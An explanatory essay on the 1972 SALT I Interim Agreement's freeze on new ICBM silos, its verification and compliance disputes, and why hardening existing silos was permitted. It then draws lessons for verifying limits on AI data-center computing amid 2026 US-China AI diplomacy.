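# SALT I's Rules on Silo Hardening, New Silos and Concealment, and Their Use for Data Centers

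## What the 1972 agreement froze and how it was checked

SALT I was the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over their long-range nuclear weapons. The talks opened in November 1969 and ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed two accords. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's missile defenses to two areas, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the signing. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) was a five-year stopgap that covered offensive missiles. It barred both countries from starting to build new missile silos, let them modernize the silos they had, and relied on each to check the other's compliance from outside its borders.

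Anyone drafting an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) computing would face a similar choice about data centers. Governments may want to protect existing sites against attack, and a rule could allow that while requiring them to declare new or underground capacity. SALT I supplies only part of such a rule, because its text never mentions hardening (strengthening a structure to survive a stronger attack) and it imposed no general duty to declare silos.

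### Missiles, silos and launchers

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile that can reach the United States from the Soviet Union, or the reverse. The negotiators counted a missile as an ICBM if it could fly farther than the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the continental United States and the northwestern edge of the Soviet mainland. By 1972 most ICBMs stood in silos, which are underground shafts with heavy lids. The silo and its firing equipment together form the launcher, and SALT I restricted launchers.

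The difference matters because a launcher can be reused. A crew can replace an old missile with a new one, and a factory can go on making spares, without anyone digging a new silo. In 1975, when American officials complained about the size of a new Soviet missile, the Soviet side answered that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles. The Defense Department recorded the exchange in a paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum.

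In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze on strategic delivery vehicles, chiefly missiles. Moscow rejected it, officially because verification would have required extensive inspections on Soviet soil. Sidney Graybeal, a former intelligence analyst who helped prepare the American side for SALT, told senators this in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He thought Soviet inferiority in 1964 was probably another main reason, since each side prefers to negotiate from strength. He said that in "the 1966 period" American thinking moved from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which US satellites and other sensors could monitor more easily. A silo takes a large, slow excavation and stays where it is, whereas a missile can be kept under a roof or moved by train. Graybeal was speaking thirteen years later, so the year is approximate, but his reason fits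 the 1972 agreement, in which nearly every limit applies to launchers.

The agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the United States was during this period fitting its missiles with several independently aimed warheads each.

### The eight articles

Article I barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but they could finish silos already under construction at signing. The article covered only fixed launchers, so it did not limit missiles on trucks or trains. Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for newer heavy ones. This addressed American concern about the SS-9, then the largest missile in the Soviet force. Article III capped submarine missile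 launchers and modern missile submarines at the numbers operational or under construction, plus any that a side built to replace older launchers.

Article IV let both sides modernize and replace their missiles and launchers within the agreement's other limits, though a separate statement barred them from significantly increasing silo dimensions in the process. Article V covered verification and banned deliberate concealment. Article VI required the parties to use a joint commission for the agreement's day-to-day business, and Article VII committed them to keep negotiating. Article VIII set a five-year term and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972.

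### A freeze without a number

A protocol to the agreement gives exact ceilings for submarines. For ICBM silos the text gives no number at all.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine launchers, base level | 656 | 740 | Protocol |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 | Protocol |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 | Protocol |
| ICBM launchers at signing | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate) | US figures, not in the agreement |

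To rise above the base level toward the ceiling, a side had to retire one older launcher for each new one it added, up to 54 for the United States and 210 for the Soviet Union.

Both ICBM figures come from American sources. A summary printed with one copy of the *Interim Agreement* lists 1,054 operational US ICBMs, with none under construction, and an estimated 1,618 Soviet ICBMs, including those under construction. The Defense Department paper attached to Connor put the number of unfinished Soviet silos at about 90. American analysts later concluded that some of those 90 were probably launch-control facilities, from which crews would direct launches elsewhere, so the estimate of 1,618 launchers probably included some silos that were never launchers.

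An analyst can catch a breach of Article I by spotting a new excavation, even if the two sides disagree about how many old silos there are. Totals did matter for submarine launchers. In 1975 US intelligence expected the Soviet side to report six submarine launchers above the 740 mark, but it reported 23. Raymond McCrory of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that American analysts checked and found the Soviet figure correct. The discrepancy came to light because the two sides had a treaty number to measure against and a duty to report the launchers they retired. For the total of ICBM silos, each side had only its own count of the other's, and they did not write down an agreed data base until they signed SALT II in 1979.

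### National technical means

Article V obliges each side to check the other with its "national technical means of verification", which the agreement never defines. In practice, the phrase meant a country's own tools for watching another from outside its territory. Each side relied mostly on satellites with cameras, and no inspectors went to the silos. The tools also included eavesdropping on signals. In 1973 the United States picked up a suspicious radar signal during Soviet missile tests, which it later raised as a possible breach of the ABM Treaty. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation, including its spy satellites.

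Graybeal distinguished monitoring, in which intelligence agencies report what the other side has built, from verification, in which political officials decide whether it amounts to a violation and how to respond. He also wanted Moscow to stay unsure how well the United States could monitor it, because he thought that uncertainty was one of the best deterrents to cheating. Such secrecy can make disputes harder to settle, since a government pressing a complaint usually has to show some of what it knows. But Graybeal said he knew of no case in which secrecy had stopped Washington from raising a question and defending its position.

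### Which texts bound the parties

Much of what SALT I required is outside its eight articles. The protocol on submarines has the same standing as the articles because the parties made it an integral part of the agreement. The heads of both delegations also initialed a set of agreed statements on the day of signing, one of which permits the completion of silos already under construction. In a common understanding, which is less formal, one delegation stated a reading and the other accepted it. For example, when the American negotiator, Ambassador Gerard Smith, put a percentage on permissible silo growth, his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this corresponded to the Soviet understanding. In a unilateral statement, one side declares its view, and the other is free to ignore or reject it.

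Graybeal told the senators that the agreement, the agreed statements and the common understandings bound both parties, without distinguishing their force. He said unilateral statements did not bind anyone and "cannot be relied upon to influence the Soviets". The White House made the same distinction in the text it released in 1972, grouping the agreed statements and common understandings as "agreed interpretations" and listing the unilateral statements separately.

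Both governments used nonbinding unilateral statements to record positions they had failed to get into the agreement. The United States gave up its proposal to ban mobile ICBM launchers but declared that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union claimed a right to add submarines if America's NATO allies did, and Smith rejected the claim.

This was not always clear in Congress. After the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, a missile larger than a unilateral American statement would have allowed, Graybeal faced the complaint that it surely violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if it did not violate the agreement itself. He answered that presentations to Congress can help explain a text but should not change its meaning. The documents support his view, so an administration that relies on its own unilateral statements to win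 support for an agreement is creating problems for later.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article VI refers to the Standing Consultative Commission, which was provided for in the ABM Treaty and has its mandate in Article XIII of that treaty. The two governments established the commission by a memorandum of 21 December 1972. Its first session opened in Geneva on 30 May 1973, and its regulations took effect the same day. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever advisers it wanted. They met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

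The commission's tasks included working out procedures for dismantling weapons and considering amendments, but it was known mostly for its work on compliance. Its mandate covered questions about obligations and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Under the second phrase, a side could ask about a strange new building without accusing the other of cheating. The mandate gave the commission no power to rule against a party. The two governments put questions to each other, and a question closed when the side that raised it was satisfied or chose to drop it.

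According to the 1976 Defense Department paper, U.S. intelligence analysts passed their findings to an interagency working group. The group sent serious or contested cases to a panel of senior officials, and the president decided in every case whether to raise the issue with Moscow.

Paragraph 8 of the regulations barred the commission from publishing its proceedings without the consent of both commissioners. Robert Buchheim, who followed Graybeal as US commissioner, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that privacy had made the exchanges candid, but conceded that it went against the American preference for openness. Graybeal added that neither commissioner could veto what the US government chose to release.

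Both men judged the commission a success, but they had run it, and the detailed record they referred the senators to was top secret, so their judgment carries somewhat less weight. How the two sides used the commission is firmer evidence. The United States asked for a special session in early 1975 to discuss compliance, and the Soviets agreed. By September 1979 the commission had completed fifteen sessions. Graybeal listed eight questions raised by the American side and five by the Soviet side, one of them about the privacy of the proceedings.

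### Data centers and the state of AI agreements

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computer servers. The servers hold specialized chips, many of them made by the American company Nvidia, that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Fast cables link the chips so that thousands of them can work on one model. The site also has an electricity supply, transformers, backup power and cooling equipment to remove the heat. Its compute capacity, the amount of AI calculation it can do, depends on the number and type of its chips and on the power supplied to them.

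A planned US licensing rule for foreign data centers would apply above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which cites the news site TechCrunch. TechCrunch estimated that threshold as roughly the full capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

Proposals for AI agreements often focus on computing, for much the same reason that American planners settled on launchers. Computing is probably the ingredient that one government has the best chance of counting in another's territory, because training a leading model takes a great many scarce chips and a power supply large enough for outsiders to look for. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, and the ideas behind it spread easily. Computing is still an indirect measure, because engineers find ways to get more out of the same chips,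 and a count of chips doesn't include those gains, much as a count of silos doesn't include extra warheads. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) instead argues for constraints on how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models, with reporting and independent audits.

As of late November 2026, no agreement limiting AI computing is in force, and none looks close. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use it to exchange practices for testing models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After President Donald Trump met President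 Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments did not put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The restrictions that do apply to computing are unilateral American ones. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that even the executive who proposed that the AI industry slow work on the most advanced models concedes that a verifiable limit between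 the United States and China may not be achievable.

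## The ban on additional launchers

The *Interim Agreement* never defines "additional", the key word in Article I's single sentence, so its meaning has to come from the dates and exceptions around it. A fixed ICBM launcher was additional if a side started building it after 1 July 1972.

### Dates and exceptions

Agreed statement B let each side complete the launchers it had "under active construction" on the day of signing, 26 May. The word "active" presumably kept either side from resuming work on an abandoned silo. Article I banned new starts only after 1 July, five weeks later. Its wording would not have banned a silo begun on 10 June, but the completion clause would not have covered that silo either. None of the disputes that reached the Standing Consultative Commission concerned this gap.

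A longer gap ran from signature to 3 October, when the agreement entered into force. On 6 May, Semenov offered that both sides observe the obligations from the day of signing. The American delegation accepted two weeks later, on the understanding that until ratification neither side would do anything the agreement would prohibit once in force, unless one of them gave notice that it no longer intended to ratify. The Soviet delegation agreed. Without this understanding, either government could have started new silos in August and argued that the agreement did not yet bind it.

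Both sides also needed launchers for test firings and for training crews. A test silo is still a working launcher, so a blanket exemption would have let a side build operational silos and call them test silos. Agreed statement D therefore ruled out any "significant increase" in test and training launchers, and allowed construction at test ranges only for testing and training. It gave no figure for "significant". The two governments defined it as an increase of 15 percent or more when they signed SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in June 1979. They also named the existing ICBM test ranges, two in each country, and barred converting test launchers into operational ones.

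### The silos that held no missiles

In 1973 the United States saw that the Soviet Union was building extra silos at several of its launch sites, with a different design from its missile silos. American officials called them III-X silos. They violated Article I if they were for missiles, but the Soviet Union said they were hardened launch-control facilities. According to a State Department compliance report of July 1979, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed with its hearing, the two countries discussed the issue again in 1975 and 1976, and the United States dropped it in early 1977. Of the eight questions the American side raised, Graybeal ranked this one second in importance to US security.

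The confusion was understandable. A launch crew has to survive the opening attack to be useful, so there is good reason to put it underground in a structure about as strong as the silos it controls. In satellite images, that structure first appears as a deep excavation at a missile base and later as a shaft with a heavy cover. American analysts had already made this mistake with some of the silos that were unfinished at signing, as Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, told President Gerald Ford in a March 1975 meeting.

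The minutes of that meeting (National Security Council, 1975) record the evidence officials had. The newer III-X silos stood close to older control facilities, which suggested that the silos were replacing them. Soviet crews had dug tunnels, constructed underground buildings and installed a great deal of electronic equipment. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that if this was a disguise for cheating, the Soviets were spending a lot of money on it. Kissinger argued that the Soviets had to have launch-control facilities, so if these silos were not the facilities, something else would have to be.

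Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, noted that the silos begun before the agreement had no old facility nearby. He suspected that the Soviets had put the later ones closer, perhaps to accommodate the Americans. A builder could also choose a nearby site to mislead observers, so proximity is fairly weak evidence. The tunnels and electronics are better evidence, because they cost a lot and a missile silo disguised as a control center would have little use for them.

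But even good evidence about what the silos were did not show what they might become. Colby described the worst case to Ford in three steps:

1. The Soviets could tear out the equipment and install a missile in about six months.
2. They might build one such silo for each group of missile silos.
3. That would give them about 150 extra launchers, which Colby said "would not be trivial".

That would have been an increase of about 9 percent over the 1,618 launchers the Americans estimated the Soviets had. Ford asked whether American intelligence wouldn't notice a conversion that took six months. Censors removed the answers from the public version of the minutes.

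Senator Henry Jackson, a critic of the SALT agreements who was then holding hearings on compliance, pressed the same point. According to Colby, Jackson did not dispute that the silos were for launch control, but wanted to know how anyone could prove that the Soviets would not use them as launchers later. "We can't prove this," Colby said. Carl Duckett, also of the CIA, added that Jackson wanted proof that the silos held no missiles, which the agency couldn't get either.

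To get around the problem, American negotiators had proposed that the Soviets destroy the old control facility or "put on a new door". Destroying the old facility would have confirmed that the new one was a replacement. Kissinger did not explain the door, but it was presumably meant to make the silo visibly unsuitable for launching a missile. He reported that the Soviets had not been very responsive.

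Neither change settled the matter. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, had predicted at the same meeting that the question would become clearer as the Soviets finished construction, and he seems to have been right. By early 1977, after another review of its intelligence, the United States had concluded that the Soviets were using the silos as launch-control facilities. It closed the discussion but kept watching for activity that might justify reopening it. The public record does not identify a single decisive photograph or intercept, but it does show that the United States accepted evidence of how the silos were being used and gave up on proof of how they would be used later.

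I think this was a reasonable reading of Article I, which restricted launchers and had no rule for structures that could become launchers.

SALT II later made that kind of cheating riskier by counting launchers by type. If the Soviets had put an ICBM in one operational III-X silo, every silo of that type would have counted toward their total, though the United States would still have had to detect the missile. If a government built a blast-proof hall beside an existing data center, its rivals would similarly be able to see the hall but would have to infer what was inside.

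### When an old launcher stops counting

A freeze on new launchers also needs a rule for retired ones. Otherwise, a side could keep its old silos in reserve while deploying the missile submarines meant to replace them. Agreed statement E left the details of this rule to the Standing Consultative Commission. Graybeal and his Soviet counterpart, General Ustinov, initialed the procedures in Geneva early on 19 June 1974. Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed them in Moscow on 3 July.

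For a silo, the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) prescribed these steps:

1. Remove the missiles, their components, the warheads and all mobile equipment from the site.
2. Dismantle the fixed equipment for launching, handling and fueling missiles, and take it away.
3. Dismantle or destroy the silo door, its rails, the exhaust ducts, the launch tube and the headworks at the top of the shaft, and take away the dismantled parts.
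4. Leave the silo open for six months, after which the owner may fill it with earth.

The other side's satellites could observe the open hole for half a year. For older missiles on open launch pads, the owner had to make an area at least 20 meters across unusable. The owner had to begin dismantling by the date the replacement submarine first left harbor under its own power for sea trials, and finish within four months. Twice a year, at the start of the commission's regular sessions, each side reported how many launchers it had dismantled and how many it was still dismantling.

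Under the general standard behind these steps, dismantling had to make a launch impossible, and any attempt to reactivate the launcher had to be detectable by national technical means. Reactivation also could not take "substantially less" time than new construction. If restoring an old silo takes about as long as digging a new one, its owner gains little by keeping it, and the other side has about as much time to notice the work.

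Later American accounts made this standard sound stricter than it was. The State Department's 1979 report described the principle as requiring reactivation to take "substantially more time" than building a new launcher. Under the signed text, a launcher that took slightly less time to restore would still have met the standard.

The procedures were demanding partly because the United States did not expect to have to follow them. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that only the Soviets were dismantling launchers at the time, so the United States proposed very rigorous rules and got about 80 percent of what it asked for.

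The Soviets soon fell behind. By early 1976 they had 51 replaced launchers to dismantle, and they missed the deadline on 41. American officials had decided to raise the matter, but the Soviets admitted the delay first. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. Howard Stoertz, a senior CIA analyst, thought the admission must have been difficult and would have needed the top leadership's approval.

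Accounts differ on what happened next. The State Department reported that the Soviets met both conditions. The columnist Jack Anderson wrote in 1979 that they had claimed to be finished in June but did not finish until October. Graybeal said only that they "did eventually get back on schedule", and the published testimony does not settle the date.

Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether missing the deadline broke the agreement itself. McCrory left that to the lawyers. Graybeal answered that the procedures were legally binding and that the Soviets had clearly violated them, the only violation he knew of. But Graybeal did not believe the Soviets had ever had more operational launchers than allowed, and McCrory said there was no evidence that they had. A launcher could be unable to fire while parts of it still awaited removal, so the violation apparently gave the Soviets no extra missiles to launch.

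In early 1975 the Soviets, in turn, questioned whether 177 disused American launchers were out of action. These were built for the Atlas and Titan I, early ICBMs that the United States had retired by the end of 1966. The United States replied that it had deactivated the launchers long before the agreement, so the dismantling procedures did not apply. It also supplied information to show that it could not reactivate them easily or quickly, and the discussion stopped in mid-1975.

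The American position was sound on the text, because the procedures covered only launchers that a side was replacing under the agreement. The Soviet question was still fair. Buchheim conceded that some of the 177 were "substantially intact", and that the United States had not destroyed them as rigorously as the later procedures required. He remarked that Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys". Graybeal was less sympathetic and thought the Soviets had raised the issue partly to keep the score even.

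Anyone who could travel in the United States could easily check the old sites. The government had sold some of them, and Senator Frank Church of Idaho mentioned one that held pesticides. Graybeal said the Soviets could consult county records or simply walk up and look. Buchheim replied that the Soviets would never accept this for verifying a treaty and would insist on national technical means. In SALT II, the United States and Soviet Union finally exempted all 177 by name. This was worth writing down because the new treaty counted launchers in reserve or mothballs until their owner dismantled them under agreed procedures.

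### Launchers that move

Article I applied only to "fixed" launchers, so it did not cover mobile ones. The United States opposed deploying them, but only in a nonbinding statement of 20 May 1972. In 1975, Colby reminded Ford that the Soviets had never agreed not to develop mobile missiles.

The Soviet Union tested a missile that raised the problem, the SS-16. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets could have deployed it, and that the American statement "may or may not have had an effect" on their decision. Senator John Glenn cited a report in *Aviation Week* that some intelligence analysts believed about 40 were already deployed. The public transcript omits McCrory's reply. Even if the report was right, the deployment would not have violated Article I.

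A protocol to SALT II, set to run until the end of 1981, barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBM launchers or flight-testing ICBMs from them. After that, mobile launchers would count toward the treaty's limits unless the parties agreed to keep the ban. The Soviet Union also agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16 while the treaty lasted. But the Senate did not approve SALT II, so it never entered into force.

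The 1972 agreement had no clause on destroying a fixed silo and digging another somewhere else. Article I probably forbade this, because the owner would still be starting a new launcher after the cutoff date. One could argue that the new silo was not "additional", particularly since Article IV allowed the "replacement" of launchers. But the agreement's only detailed replacement scheme let a side trade old ICBM launchers for submarine launchers and made no provision for new silos.

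Article IV of SALT II repeated the ban on additional fixed launchers and added a separate undertaking "not to relocate fixed ICBM launchers", which suggests that the negotiators did not want to rely on the word "additional" alone. The ban on relocation also makes monitoring simpler. If a side may relocate its silos, an analyst who spots a new excavation has to find out whether the owner has destroyed an old silo in exchange. If relocation is banned, a new ICBM silo outside a test range is a violation whatever has happened to the old ones.

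## Why hardening existing silos was allowed

Both sides could harden their existing silos because Article IV of the *Interim Agreement* let them modernize their launchers, and no other clause limited how strong a silo could be.

### The legal basis

Article IV's single sentence permits "modernization and replacement" of the missiles and launchers covered by the agreement, subject to its other provisions. A silo is part of a launcher, so this permission extends to silos. If the article had covered only missiles, a side could have replaced an old missile with a new one but might have had to argue over whether it could rebuild the shaft. The agreement doesn't define modernization, but a thicker door or better springs under the missile would fit the word's ordinary meaning.

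The other provisions didn't prohibit hardening. Article I banned starting additional silos, and Article II banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. Strengthening an existing silo did neither. Agreed Statement C limited a silo's dimensions but not its strength. Hardening would probably have been lawful even without Article IV, since states may generally do what their treaties don't forbid. But Semenov himself called the accord an "Interim Freeze Agreement", and Article IV made it difficult to argue that the freeze extended to quality.

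Officials said little at the time about why hardening was allowed. The State Department's report to Nixon of 10 June 1972 gave three examples of work the agreement did not prohibit: fitting Minuteman III missiles into existing ICBM launchers, converting submarine launchers for Poseidon missiles, and building new submarines to replace old ones. It did not mention hardening. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records the Moscow talks just before the signing, in which neither Kissinger nor Gromyko disputed the phrase "modernization and replacement". On silos, they bargained over whether a rebuilt one could be larger, and by how much.

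The closest thing to a direct statement of the reason predates the agreement. In October 1970, Senator Jackson asked Smith what the United States could do if better Soviet missiles threatened Minuteman, the main American ICBM. Smith answered, "You can harden to a certain extent." He was describing an earlier American proposal, which would also have allowed 250 large missiles in silos of any hardness.

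Jackson read this answer aloud at a hearing in July 1972 and listed the options that Washington had since given up, including a strong missile defense for the silos, the 250 large missiles, and moving missiles to sea or onto mobile launchers. His witness, Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, agreed that these options were gone (*Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). Neither man said that the United States had given up hardening its existing silos. Jackson was looking for concessions to criticize, so he would probably have mentioned hardening if the United States had given it up.

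There is also some evidence that the Pentagon told Congress about its plans. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a Heritage Foundation paper, reports that the Defense Department had decided to meet the near-term Soviet threat by hardening silos further and defending the missile fields, citing testimony by John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, at the 1972 hearings on the agreement. The United States then hardened its silos while the agreement was in force. The Soviets complained about the shelters that crews had put over the silos during this work, but not about the hardening.

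### How engineers harden a silo

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air. Overpressure is the amount by which the pressure in that wave exceeds normal air pressure, which is about 15 pounds per square inch (psi). American engineers rated a silo by the peak overpressure, in psi, that it could survive. According to *Insuring Survivability*, Air Force planners found that an overpressure of only 10 psi would disable the vehicles they were considering for mobile missiles.

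A silo withstands a blast much better because it is underground. The blast wave travels along the surface and hits anything standing above it with full force, but a silo exposes little more than its lid. The lid is a thick slab of steel and concrete, and it must still be able to open afterward, possibly with debris on top. Engineers also reinforce the rim that supports the lid, as well as the walls below, which the shaken ground squeezes from outside.

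Even if a silo's walls hold, the ground can jerk sideways quickly enough to smash the missile against them. Engineers therefore hang the missile on springs and dampers and leave a gap around it, known as rattle space. More rattle space allows more movement but leaves less room for the missile.

In *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND Corporation study for the Air Force, Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975) thought that the rattle space and the missile's alignment for launch had replaced the silo structure as the main weak points of the upgraded Minuteman silos.

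### The American and Soviet programs

The first Minuteman silos, in 1962, could withstand about 100 psi, and a version introduced in 1963 could withstand 300. The 1970s upgrade was meant to raise this to about 2,000 psi. Builder and colleagues reported that the Air Force was due to finish upgrading two of its six Minuteman wings in 1975 and the last in 1979. Elsewhere in the same study they gave the goal as "at least 1000 psi", so the 2,000 figure is best treated as an estimate.

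The Air Force combined the hardening with a new system for sending target data to the missiles. The system cut the time to change one missile's target from 24 hours to 36 minutes, and the time to retarget the whole force from 45 days to 10 hours. The same construction program therefore made the missiles harder to destroy and more useful in a war, and Article IV permitted both changes.

The upgrade did less for the electricity supply. It extended each silo's battery life from 6 hours to 20, but beyond that the missiles depended on diesel generators outside the silos, most of them far less protected. Builder and colleagues worked through an attack by 1,000 warheads of 1.2 megatons each, with a median miss of 3,500 feet:

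- About 840 silos would survive and could run on batteries for less than a day.
- Only about 165 generators would survive, and after failures to start, about 125 silos would still be working on the second day.
- As breakdowns accumulated, fewer than 60 missiles would be ready to fire after a month.

This mattered a great deal to a government that planned to hold missiles in reserve, but hardly at all to one that planned to retaliate within hours.

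The Soviet Union rebuilt many of its silos in the mid-1970s for a new generation of missiles, some of them larger than the ones they replaced. Builder and colleagues calculated that one Minuteman III warhead, with a median miss of 1,000 feet, had a 55 percent chance of destroying an older type of Soviet silo and an 18 percent chance of destroying a new one. Aiming three warheads at the same new silo would have raised the chance to only about 45 percent.

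### The stability argument

Each government had an obvious reason to protect its own missiles. The argument for letting its rival do the same is less obvious. It goes as follows:

1. Each government wants to deter an attack by being able to retaliate after one.
2. If an attack would destroy its missiles in their silos, it has to launch them before the enemy warheads land. An ICBM took about 30 minutes to arrive, so leaders would have to decide within that time, using warning signals that could be wrong.
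3. If enough missiles would survive, leaders can wait until they know what has happened.
4. The other side then gains less by striking first, and has less reason to fear that its rival is about to fire early.

If this is right, harder Soviet silos also made Americans somewhat safer, because Soviet leaders would be under less pressure to launch on a false alarm.

The two delegations argued about the second premise in 1970, according to *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), an internal paper of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). On 27 April, Semenov said that early-warning systems might let a country launch its ICBMs before an attack arrived, so that the enemy would hit empty silos. Two weeks later, Smith asked whether Semenov meant that a government should launch on the "possibly fallible" readings of such systems. Smith said the United States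 emphasized survivability "precisely to avoid" having to do that.

Semenov replied that he hadn't been discussing accidental or unauthorized launches, and pointed to American officials' remarks about launching on warning. Smith then quoted the US defense secretary, Melvin Laird, who had called the strategy very dangerous, and invited the Soviets to make a similar statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification but apparently did not make one. The American delegation suspected that the Soviets thought launch on warning was already US policy. That would have explained why the Soviets did not take American worries about vulnerable silos very seriously, since hardening matters little if the missiles are launched before an attack arrives.

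The argument is sound within limits, but it overstates the role of ICBMs. Both countries also had missile submarines and bombers, so losing its silos would not have disarmed either side, and the pressure to fire early was weaker than the second premise implies. The argument also assumes that a missile in a silo is a weapon of retaliation, but a missile accurate enough to destroy enemy silos threatens the other side however well protected it is. According to Builder and colleagues, the theory of the time held that a crisis becomes more dangerous when either side's missiles become more vulnerable or better at destroying silos. Hardening made missiles less vulnerable, but Article IV also left both sides free to improve their guidance.

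### How much protection hardness buys

A standard formula shows how hardness and accuracy offset each other. It uses two distances. The lethal radius, LR, is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the median miss distance, so half of all warheads land within it. For a warhead that arrives and explodes, the probability of destroying the silo is:

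P = 1 − 0.5^((LR / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the probability is one half. The square comes from assuming that aiming errors follow a normal distribution in both directions, which makes the chance of a warhead landing outside a circle 0.5 raised to the square of the circle's radius in CEPs. The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that a silo always fails if the warhead lands within the lethal radius and never fails if it lands outside.

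The last column of the illustrative table shows how many of 1,000 silos would survive an attack with one working warhead aimed at each.

| | Lethal radius (nautical miles) | CEP (nautical miles) | Chance of destruction | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original silo | 0.30 | 0.25 | 63% | about 370 |
| Hardened silo | 0.15 | 0.25 | 22% | about 780 |
| Hardened silo, more accurate missile | 0.15 | 0.125 | 63% | about 370 |

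Halving the lethal radius requires making a silo about eight times as hard. Close to a large explosion, peak overpressure falls roughly with the cube of distance, so the lethal radius varies with the cube root of the warhead's yield divided by the silo's hardness. Going from 300 to 2,000 psi, a factor of 6.7, shrinks the lethal radius by about 47 percent, so the second row of the table is close to what the Minuteman upgrade was supposed to achieve.

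The estimates for Soviet silos imply a similar improvement. A fall from 55 to 18 percent, with the same warhead and accuracy, means that the lethal radius halved. That suggests the new silos were about eight times as hard as the old ones, though this is a rough inference because Builder and colleagues rated the silos with coded vulnerability numbers rather than in psi.

An attacker can cancel an eightfold increase in hardness by building warheads with eight times the yield, or by halving the CEP. Improving guidance was more practical, and both countries were already working on it.

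### Accuracy overtakes hardness

In 1975, estimates of the CEP of existing Soviet ICBMs ranged from 1,500 to 6,000 feet. The lower figure is about the 0.25 nautical miles in the table. Some projections for the missiles then entering service went as low as 600 feet. At that accuracy, a single warhead would have an 80 percent chance of destroying the hardened silo in the table. Builder and colleagues concluded that the hardness of American silos would become "relatively unimportant" if analysts came to estimate Soviet CEPs at about 1,000 feet or less.

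Van Cleave had warned of this in 1972, before the upgrade was under way. He expected the Soviets to improve their existing missiles, which the agreement allowed, while the United States had given up most other ways of protecting its own. He thought that within five years the Soviets might be able to destroy the American land-based force with as little as a fifth or a quarter of their arsenal. The United States would then have "very little alternative to launch on warning", the policy Smith had said survivability was meant to avoid.

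The most technical reply from the silos' defenders concerned fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. Builder and colleagues calculated that two warheads aimed at the same silo would have to arrive at least 3 to 5 seconds apart. But all the warheads aimed at neighboring silos had to arrive within 10 to 18 seconds, before shock waves from the explosions could throw them off. Some analysts thought dust and debris would then block further attacks for up to an hour. By 1975 there was general agreement that an attacker could not reliably fit three warheads per silo into the 10 to 18 seconds, and even two was in dispute.

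This was a good reply while each warhead was likely to miss. In the table's second row, one warhead has a 22 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two have only a 39 percent chance. With the better accuracy of the third row, two warheads have an 86 percent chance, so the attacker doesn't need a third. Builder and colleagues recognized that fratricide therefore made accuracy even more important.

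Another reply was that Soviet planners could never be sure the missiles would still be in their silos when Soviet warheads arrived. Nixon had rejected relying solely on launch on warning, but the Soviets couldn't count on an American president to wait for the warheads to land. That uncertainty may well have deterred an attack. The argument was an awkward defense of hardening, though, because it depended on the risk of a launch on warning, which hardening was supposed to reduce.

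The optimists overestimated how long the silos would stay safe. In 1973 Lieutenant General William Evans, the Air Force's head of research and development, told Congress that Minuteman III would be survivable through the 1980s. But in January 1980, shortly after the Minuteman upgrade was due to finish, Defense Secretary Harold Brown expected that within a year or two the Soviets could threaten most American silos with a fairly small part of their ICBM force (quoted in *Insuring Survivability*).

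Both better accuracy and more warheads contributed to this. If each of the heaviest Soviet missiles had carried one large warhead, the number SALT I permitted could have targeted less than a third of the American silos. But the newest heavy missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. Jackson had counted 313 Soviet silos for heavy missiles, and SS-18s in all of them could have carried about three warheads for every American silo.

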